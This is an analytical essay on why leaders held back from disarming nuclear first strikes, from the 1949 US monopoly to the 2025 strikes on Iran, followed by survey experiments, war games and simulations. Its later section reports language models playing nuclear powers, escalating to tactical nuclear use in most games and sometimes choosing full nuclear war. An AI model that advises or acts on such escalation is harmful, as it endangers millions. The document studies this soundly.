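The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (winter 1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how the US government reacted as its nuclear lead began to run out. He found that serious people inside the government discussed preventive war.

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could attack America with atomic bombs only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into American harbours. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans become "aggressors for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic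 bases in a week if someone gave the order. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Truman's advisers also objected that an atomic attack wouldn't make Moscow surrender. NSC 68, the strategy paper they gave him in April 1950, judged that the Soviet Union would still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia afterward. It could occupy Paris even though it could barely threaten American cities such as Chicago.

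Trachtenberg argues that rearmament then greatly improved the American position, so the temptation was stronger under President Eisenhower. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. That September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the idea of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this would betray the country's founding principles.

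Eisenhower decided against preventive war, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled it out. One of his reasons was that victory looked worthless. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a starving region that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok and had no government. In the formula's terms, he doubted that G, the gain from a successful strike, was worth much.

American cities were also becoming much easier to hit. *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes secret reports to the president that show this change. A 1954 report estimated that a Soviet attack in 1957 would kill up to 9.6 million people in American industrial areas. Three years later, the estimate for an attack in 1960 was between 46 and 85 million. Both estimates are for a Soviet first strike, and retaliation by a damaged force would have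 killed fewer people. Even so, anyone who read the reports could see that the United States was losing the chance to strike first without heavy losses.

Lieber and Press believe the small Soviet nuclear force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, according to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of their book and three others. They also believe that if fighting had broken out, the force would have attracted an attack because it was both dangerous and vulnerable. The United States never fought the Soviet Union directly, so only the peacetime claim has been tested.

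### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to settle the status of Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the wall. President Kennedy had one nuclear plan, SIOP-62, to use if a war over the city escalated. At full strength it would have sent about 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Its planners expected it to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

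Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on McGeorge Bundy's staff, doubted that any president would order this if the Soviet army beat back a few American divisions. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a memorandum dated 5 September, he asked the military to plan a smaller first strike on the bases of Soviet long-range forces. In his rough sketch, about 55 bombers would fly in low to begin attacking 88 targets, and the initial raid would probably kill between 500,000 and a million people. He wrote that the United States had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

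Kaysen also estimated that 5 to 13 million people would die if only a few megatons hit American cities, because a handful of large bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago. He thought the Soviet force could deliver between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so a few megatons was less than 1 per cent of the total. A raid that destroyed 99 per cent of Soviet striking power could therefore still have led to millions of American deaths.

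Kaysen acknowledged that there might be more Soviet missile sites than he had counted, that the bombers might have moved to other airfields, and that submarines might already be at sea. He called his assumption that a quarter of the American bombers would be lost "quite arbitrary". SIOP-62 assigned several weapons to many of its targets, and the average chance that at least one would explode at a given target was 87 per cent. At that rate, Kaysen's attack would have missed about 11 of its 88 targets.

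Kaysen planned such a risky attack because the alternative might be worse. He wrote that the choice might be between his raid and SIOP-62, under which the military expected at least 16 million American casualties. His memorandum is the closest a real adviser came to the earlier example of a president who strikes first to lose two cities instead of twenty.

Kennedy took the study seriously enough to ask about it. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, forwarded a list of questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles. The questions were meant to probe weaknesses, including the United States' inability to carry out a surprise first strike limited to Soviet military targets.

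According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Power then told Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. Power also doubted the latest intelligence estimate, which gave the Soviet Union only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles, so he wasn't sure how many missiles a first strike would have to destroy. Kennedy didn't comment on the advice, but he asked how quickly the Soviet Union could fire its missiles. A week later he learned that alert crews with fuelled missiles could do it in 5 to 10 minutes, while crews on routine standby might need three hours.

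General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 and never took up Kaysen's plan. In October Khrushchev dropped his deadline, so Kennedy never had to choose. Some of Kennedy's staff were appalled by the plan. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed Kaysen, reports that the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen told Kaysen he was crazy. In a 1986 television interview, summarised in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (Digital Commonwealth, 1986), Kaysen said that he and his colleague Henry Rowen had never urged the government to put the plan in place.

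Some writers make the episode sound closer to an attack than it was. Citing notes from a National Security Council meeting, The American Prospect (1994) reported that in July 1961 some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently expected a period of missile superiority in late 1963, perhaps enough for a successful first strike. But the National Security Archive says those at the meeting heard an analysis of a Soviet surprise attack on the United States, not a plan for an American one.

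### Cuba, 1962

A year later the United States had an even larger lead. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory. According to a secret study given to Kennedy in August 1962, the balance after a nuclear war would favour the United States, but millions of people would die on both sides. Coming out ahead would therefore not have saved American cities.

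The American nuclear lead helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Moscow suspected Washington found a first strike attractive, and that American missiles in Turkey were a key reason Khrushchev put his own in Cuba. From Cuba, even shorter-range missiles could hit American cities.

Kennedy's advisers debated a conventional air strike on those missiles. *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) records the arguments of 20 October. The Joint Chiefs wanted the air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, presented the case for a naval blockade. He said that a surprise attack was contrary to American tradition, and that sudden military action might provoke a Soviet response that ended in general war. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become ready to fire if the United States waited.

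The next day Taylor, who had replaced Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the best the military could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. About three dozen had reached Cuba, so missing a tenth would have left three or four, each able to destroy a city. Conditions were about as favourable as they could get for a disarming attack. The targets were on an island 90 miles from Florida, American aircraft photographed them from low altitude, and the planners had hundreds of bombers.

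An article in The New York Review of Books reports that the first nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October, and that all the warheads for the two types of missile were there by the end of the crisis. American intelligence did not confirm their presence at the time. It also missed the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had for use against an invasion. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter on Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, concludes that the tougher action Nitze wanted would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against American troops in Cuba.

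Kennedy chose the blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove US missiles from Turkey. On 5 December, in a recorded conversation published as *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (National Security Archive), Kennedy said the United States couldn't carry out a first strike without suffering "an inordinate amount of damage". It couldn't be sure of its targets, he explained, because some might be well protected and others might be on submarines.

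This is the best direct evidence for the sceptics' argument. Kennedy had a huge advantage in weapons, but he cited doubt about the targets and fear of the damage as reasons not to use it. Yet in the same conversation he said that one purpose of the weapons was to strike the Soviet Union first if it seemed about to attack, which is pre-emption. His views fit the formula, which predicts restraint when waiting looks safe and willingness to strike when it doesn't.

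In 1963 the same secret committee simulated a nuclear war for each year from 1964 to 1968. According to its *Oral Presentation* (Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1963), both countries suffered very severe damage, whether the United States attacked pre-emptively or the Soviet Union struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a nuclear stalemate, but American war plans kept the option of pre-emption.

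### China's nuclear programme, 1963 and 1964

China was close to its first nuclear test and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe this case in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (International Security, 2000/01).

Kennedy was the most important person to favour action against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept an American attack on it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The Joint Chiefs examined options that included sabotage and bombing, and Taiwan proposed sending commandos.

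Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, since the United States could easily destroy China in return. Bombing would probably only delay the programme, and the Americans weren't certain that they had found all the important sites. Their doubts were justified, since they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from an enrichment plant whose progress they had underestimated.

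In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They did not rule out an attack if the United States and China were already at war. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain this decision. Johnson was running for election as the peace candidate, and an attack could have led to a conventional war in Asia. Officials also came to think that they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, so waiting seemed safe.

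### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union threatened China, which by then had the bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear installations.

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. China had tested eight devices, including a hydrogen bomb, and had a few missiles and bombers that might have reached cities in the Soviet Far East. Moscow couldn't rule out losing one of those cities, and it also had to consider a long ground war against a country of some 800 million people. The defector Arkady Shevchenko later wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat with very large bombs, while a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that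 a full nuclear attack risked world war and a small one would leave the Soviet Union in an endless conflict.

In September the State Department said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the fighting grew into a major war. A week later the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

Historians don't know whether the Soviet leaders were close to attacking or only wanted China to think so. Many of the records that would settle the question remain closed. The threat helped bring China to talks it had been avoiding, which fits Pimpale's view that a state can gain from a disarming capability without using it. But the threat also harmed Soviet interests. China's leaders scattered from Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, and within three years they had welcomed President Nixon.

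### Tracking Soviet submarines

In the later Cold War, the United States had part of what it needed to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, but it didn't attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

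In their 2015 article "Stalking the Secure Second Strike", Austin Long and Brendan Green use declassified documents and interviews with former officials to argue that the navy had tracked these submarines better than the public knew. They also describe progress in locating mobile missiles on land. Civilian experts in the 1970s and 1980s generally described submarines as invulnerable, so these findings are a reason not to rely on unclassified studies. But claims about classified operations are hard to check, and retired officers may remember their successes better than the submarines they lost track of.

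By most accounts, Moscow learned how exposed its submarines were from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began selling secrets in the late 1960s. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter, and new longer-range missiles let them stay close to home. This supports the view that a rival can restore its deterrent once it notices a weakness. But the recovery took many years, and the Soviet navy had not detected the problem itself.

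Even if the United States had been able to track every Soviet submarine, it could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles in the early 1980s. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would have left 14, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to come close to that. No president had to decide what to do with the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, because the United States lacked the other capabilities it required.

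### Attacks on states that could not answer in kind

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and American bombers joined nine days later. All these attacks were conventional, and none of the target states had a nuclear weapon.

In 1981, the Israeli government believed it would soon lose its chance to bomb Iraq's reactor, because once Iraq loaded it with fuel, an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had one known target and no nuclear retaliation to fear, so he attacked before that deadline.

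The Syrian case shows how much the decision to strike depends on who makes it. Israel shared its evidence with Washington in the spring of 2007 and asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. American intelligence agencies were very confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, since they hadn't found the other facilities needed to make a bomb. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, Bush refused to attack on that evidence. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had much the same evidence and ordered the attack. He kept quiet about it afterwards, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

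Iran retaliated with about 550 ballistic missiles. Israel said its defences stopped most of those that threatened populated areas, but several dozen got through and killed about 30 people. A government can decide to accept losses on that scale, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same rate of interception would have left Israel destroyed.

The attackers also accepted incomplete results. After the war, international inspectors could not verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. Because Iran had no bombs, this meant only that its programme might recover. If Iran had already turned the uranium into bombs, an attack that left it unaccounted for would have been a disaster for Israel.

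These attacks are consistent with the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters, but they are not enough to isolate its effect, because the targets were also much weaker than Russia or China, with far smaller conventional forces and no comparable allies willing to fight for them. The United States did not attack China in 1964, although China was no more able than Iraq to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

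### Why leaders held back

Most of these governments had several reasons not to attack, so it is hard to tell which one was decisive. The table compares the seven cases of restraint on the points most relevant to the argument about AI.

| Case | Could the rival have hit the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons? | Would an attack have removed the nuclear threat? | Did leaders fear that the chance was passing? |
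|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–49 | No | For a few years at most | Some advisers did |
| United States, 1950–54 | Barely, but more each year | Uncertain, and Europe would still have been exposed | Yes |
| Berlin, 1961 | Yes | Perhaps, with luck | Little sign of it |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | No | Yes, as more missiles became ready |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | It would have caused a delay | Yes |
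| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Perhaps a few | Uncertain | Probably |
| Soviet submarines, 1960s–80s | Yes | No | Little sign of it |

Kennedy's own words show that fear of losing cities influenced him. The same fear probably influenced Moscow in 1969. It can't explain American restraint during the nuclear monopoly or towards China in 1964, and it mattered little in 1950. The main reasons for restraint in those years were the shortage of bombs, the Soviet army's position in Europe, moral objections and the lack of any pressing need to attack.

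Some of these reasons would be weaker for a state with a large lead in AI. It would have plenty of weapons, and if its conventional forces were also far ahead, the rival's army would threaten its allies less. Moral objections might be stronger than in 1950, after eight decades without the use of a nuclear weapon in war. Whether the leading state felt it needed to attack would depend on what it expected a rival to do after catching up.

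The military usually pressed harder for attack than the politicians did. Anderson, Power and the Joint Chiefs of 1962 all wanted to act sooner than the presidents they served. But Kaysen and Matthews were civilians, and Ridgway, a general, argued against preventive war, so civilian control is not a complete safeguard. Eisenhower and Kennedy also had weeks or months to ask questions, which a leader with a short window to act might not have.

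None of the seven governments believed both that it could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons and that it would soon lose the ability to do so. Eisenhower's came closest. He saw the American lead shrinking, but he couldn't protect Europe and didn't want what victory would have brought. Begin, facing a country without nuclear weapons, could destroy his whole target but only for a limited time, and he attacked.

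Seven cases would be thin evidence even if they all matched the one in question. If seven governments held back, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 9 chance that the next one attacks. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, but none of these presidents or prime ministers was in the position of a leader whose AI had found every enemy missile.

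## Experiments and war games: what people and AI models choose

No adviser has been able to tell a president that AI has found every one of a rival's missiles, but researchers can invent such situations and ask people or AI models what they would do. Most of their studies test how strong the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons is, and few test how people react to a risk of retaliation.

### What the public would support

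In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons in Syria. The president could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about one respondent in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

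The odds of success mattered, so the taboo isn't absolute. Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge them mostly by their military usefulness. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is also a fear of retaliation, though the retaliation might come years later and from a state other than the one attacked.

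Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, modelled their scenario on President Truman's choice in 1945. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 (Stanford News, 2017). In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship, and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, in which case about 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb an Iranian city. Different respondents read about different air strikes. The first two results below come from Sagan and Valentino's summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the third from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017).

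| Air strike offered instead of the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

Support fell by 11 points when the strike was nuclear but killed the same number of people. It fell by only eight more when the strike killed twenty times as many. War on the Rocks reports that at least 59 per cent of respondents would have supported a president who had ordered any of the three strikes, including some who would have chosen differently themselves.

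In these scenarios, neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could have destroyed an American city, so q was zero and the surveys measured only C, the weight of the moral and political objections to striking at all. The results suggest that C is lower than believers in a nuclear taboo had hoped, at least for the public. They can't show how many respondents would still have chosen the nuclear strike if it had carried a 1 per cent chance of losing Chicago.

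One of the experimenters similarly said in Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that he wouldn't apply the findings directly to North Korea. The article notes that North Korea could at least hit South Korea, Japan and the American troops based in the region. It adds that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal to use nuclear weapons, whereas the military chiefs in the invented story gave no opinion.

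Later experiments have varied the Iran story. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series, begun in 2019, in which the number of American soldiers expected to die ranged from none to 40,000. It concludes that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war", because so much depends on context and on the individual. If that is right, the confidence threshold may vary widely from person to person, and a rival would need to know one particular president's threshold.

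Americans don't seem unusual. In parallel experiments that Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino published in 2022, Israelis were more willing to support nuclear use than Americans, Britons or the French. When Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) asked Russians about a war with NATO, which could retaliate, most disapproved of using nuclear weapons. Their disapproval could reflect fear of retaliation, moral aversion or both.

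Foreign opinion could also raise C. Schwartz (2024) quotes an official prediction from the early Cold War that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a much larger proportion of people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. A president who needed allied bases or trade after the strike would have to take those doubts into account.

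Critics doubt that such surveys measure real attitudes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the invented scenarios have no real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence "impressive, if contested" but criticizes the theory behind it. A simpler problem is that the respondents are members of the public, who don't give the order to launch.

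### Officials around a table

In "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 political-military war games that American officials, officers and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none.

So fear of direct retaliation can't explain all of their restraint. They may have known more than the public about what nuclear weapons do, or thought harder about how allies and later enemies would react. They may also have been more cautious because they had to defend their choices to colleagues, which people answering a survey don't have to do.

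We can't tell from the records which of these mattered most. The organisers hardly ever ran the same game twice from the same starting point, so Pauly couldn't isolate the effect of any one condition. The games are also very different from the case of an AI lead. By the early 1960s, few American players could have believed that a first strike would leave their own cities untouched, and no adviser in the game could credibly have promised that it would.

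### A cyberweapon against the rival's command network

The game closest to the question does include something like that promise. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and universities. About 71 per cent of the players were American and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which had a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength, "Other State".

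In the first round, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region, claimed the territory and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each round from a list of 16 possible actions.

The experimenters randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network. Teams with an exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks, though nobody knew for how long. Teams with a vulnerability learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their own network.

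| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, round 1 | Used the exploit, round 2 | Used nuclear weapons, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, six with the exploit alone and three with both. The difference between six and three could easily be luck. But if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had it would be only about 1 in 500.

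Most teams still held back. Even among those that had only the exploit, 79 per cent didn't use nuclear weapons against an invader that was considering using its own. One player proposed a disarming strike, in which the cyberattack would prevent retaliation and nuclear weapons would follow, but the team rejected it. Another reported being removed as head of government by colleagues for pushing to use the arsenal. Schneider and colleagues take this restraint as evidence that the nuclear taboo remains strong, which is hard to reconcile with the Iran surveys. The players may have been more restrained because they had to consider retaliation, unlike Sagan and Valentino's respondents.

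The teams were much less cautious about attacking the command network. Many thought the cyberattack was covert and less likely than an air strike to cause escalation. It also led them into wider attacks. In the second round, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of their plans included a cyberattack on its command network. Nineteen of those 39 plans combined the cyberattack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes or special forces raids.

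This matters because the sceptics assume that a president would weigh the whole strike at once and demand near-certainty of escaping retaliation. A government might instead begin with a cyberattack that seems safe, then bomb the rival's launchers while its network is down, and face the nuclear decision only when the rival is about to recover. Waiting would then look very dangerous, so the president might strike with much less certainty than he or she would have demanded at the start.

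The players also trusted the exploit more than its description justified. The cards describing the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly identical language, yet teams tended to rely on the exploit and play down the vulnerability. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their second-round plans anyway, and people who make that assumption are unlikely to insist on 598 clean tests.

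Vulnerable teams behaved less dangerously than Schelling's idea of a reciprocal fear of surprise attack would suggest. No team's plan linked using nuclear weapons with fear about its own network. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first round and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made them more restrained, some because they doubted their own deterrent still worked. This gives some support to Pimpale's view that a state with a disarming capability would have leverage without firing.

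But some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the command network. Since more than four in five teams with the exploit used it in the second round, that order might well have started a nuclear war against a live opponent. The game had no live opponent, so no team found out how the other side would have responded.

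The game differs from the case of an AI lead in several other ways:

- The two states were equally strong. When the experimenters asked what would change if they weren't, at least 40 per cent of players expected to make more use of cyberattacks.
- The exploit blocked a launch only for a time, so the weapons would still have been there afterwards.
- "High probability" could mean 80 per cent to one player and 99 to another.
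- The results count any use of nuclear weapons, not only attempts to disarm the rival.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change what people do. They say such a capability is unlikely unless the target's network is highly centralised and has few backups. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that centralised command networks are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A rival that decentralised its network would therefore make the exploit less effective and less tempting to use.

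### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with no human players. Each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

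| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Full nuclear war (the bottom row) was rare, occurring in one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of a scenario built on fear of a first strike. In Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions, which the accident rule then raised to the maximum, but some of his footnotes describe full nuclear war as the model's own choice.

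Two of the three cases, including one of GPT-5.2's two, came from the first-strike scenario. This fits Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear better than the human teams' behaviour did, but three cases are too few to conclude much.

Deadlines seemed to have a larger effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne describes models that escalated in the last turns when they faced certain defeat at the deadline.

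This result seems relevant to a state whose AI lead is running out, because a closing window of vulnerability is also a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. The models that gambled at the end were also losing, whereas a state with a large AI lead would be winning and could let the deadline pass without being defeated.

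The games gave the models little reason to avoid nuclear war. Every game produced a winner, and some ended in a "knockout" by nuclear strike, so a losing model could win by escalating. A real president would not consider it a win to destroy the enemy but lose New York. For the models, L in the formula may have been no greater than the loss from an ordinary defeat. Payne found that no model ever made even a small concession, as one might expect from a player that can lose only the game.

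Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues presented language models and national security experts with a crisis scenario between the United States and China. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

### Whether a leader would listen to a model

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that few governments would let a language model decide whether to launch, because political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice when they disagree with it. American law calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

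The article argues that researchers and policymakers worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. It cites Payne's study as an example, saying that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. But in Payne's overview of the results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

The article is persuasive about who would give the order. It is weaker about advice, because a leader who would never obey a model might still rely on one to map enemy launchers or estimate the chance of retaliation. Advice can be dangerous even when it agrees with the leader's judgement, since a president who already wants to strike may need only a reassuring estimate to go ahead.

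The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* recommends using experimental war games to study how AI influences real people making hard decisions. AI Frontiers warns of human overconfidence, and suggests that a leader who believed his military AI was 85 per cent better than his enemy's might feel invincible.

In Schneider and colleagues' game, players received a card with an assessment that an attack would probably work. Most of them acted on it without knowing who had made the assessment or how. In a real crisis, an AI system might supply that assessment, and the game's results suggest that a president could trust it whether or not it deserved that trust.

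### An experiment that would come closer

No published study appears to have asked people whether they would launch a disarming strike given a stated, small probability of losing their own cities. The Iran surveys set that probability at zero, Schneider and colleagues left it vague, and Payne's AI models had no real cities to lose.

An experiment could fill this gap with a single story. The respondent is president, and a first strike could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, but the rival will have countermeasures in place within three months. The number of people the strike would kill stays the same throughout. Researchers would vary three things at random:

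| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Chance that retaliation destroys ten American cities | 0, 0.5, 5 or 20 per cent |
| What happens if the president waits | The rival becomes safe from attack and peace continues, or there is a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war that destroys the same ten cities |
| Who estimates the chance of retaliation | A panel of intelligence officers, an AI with a long record of checked predictions, or an AI without one |

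That makes 24 versions. If the taboo is what restrains people, few will support a strike even when the chance of retaliation is zero. If people refuse any risk to their own cities, support will collapse once that chance reaches 0.5 per cent, however dangerous it is to wait. If they reason like the president in the formula, support will collapse at a low chance of retaliation when waiting is safe, but hold up until about 20 per cent when waiting is dangerous.

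The last two possibilities differ in how the danger of waiting changes the effect of the risk, and researchers need a large sample to measure that. They would need nearly 800 people for each of the eight combinations of risk and waiting, or about 6,300 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point difference. They could recruit that many people for an online survey.

Researchers could not recruit 6,300 former ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs, but with a few dozen they could measure each person's confidence threshold directly. They would start with a 20 per cent chance of retaliation and lower it until the person would strike. They could then repeat the test with the risk estimate coming from a different source. Someone who accepts a 5 per cent risk when intelligence officers estimate it, but only 1 per cent when an AI does, is acting as if the true risk were five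 times the AI's estimate.

The same people could then decide in groups, since fellow players restrained some of the boldest participants in Schneider and colleagues' game. Some groups could read "a high probability of success" instead of a number, which would show what probability people have in mind when they act on those words. Others could play against a live opponent who might notice the preparations and disperse its launchers.

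Such an experiment would be better for finding out what raises or lowers the threshold than for measuring its true level. Because no real cities would be at risk, participants might accept odds that would frighten a real president.
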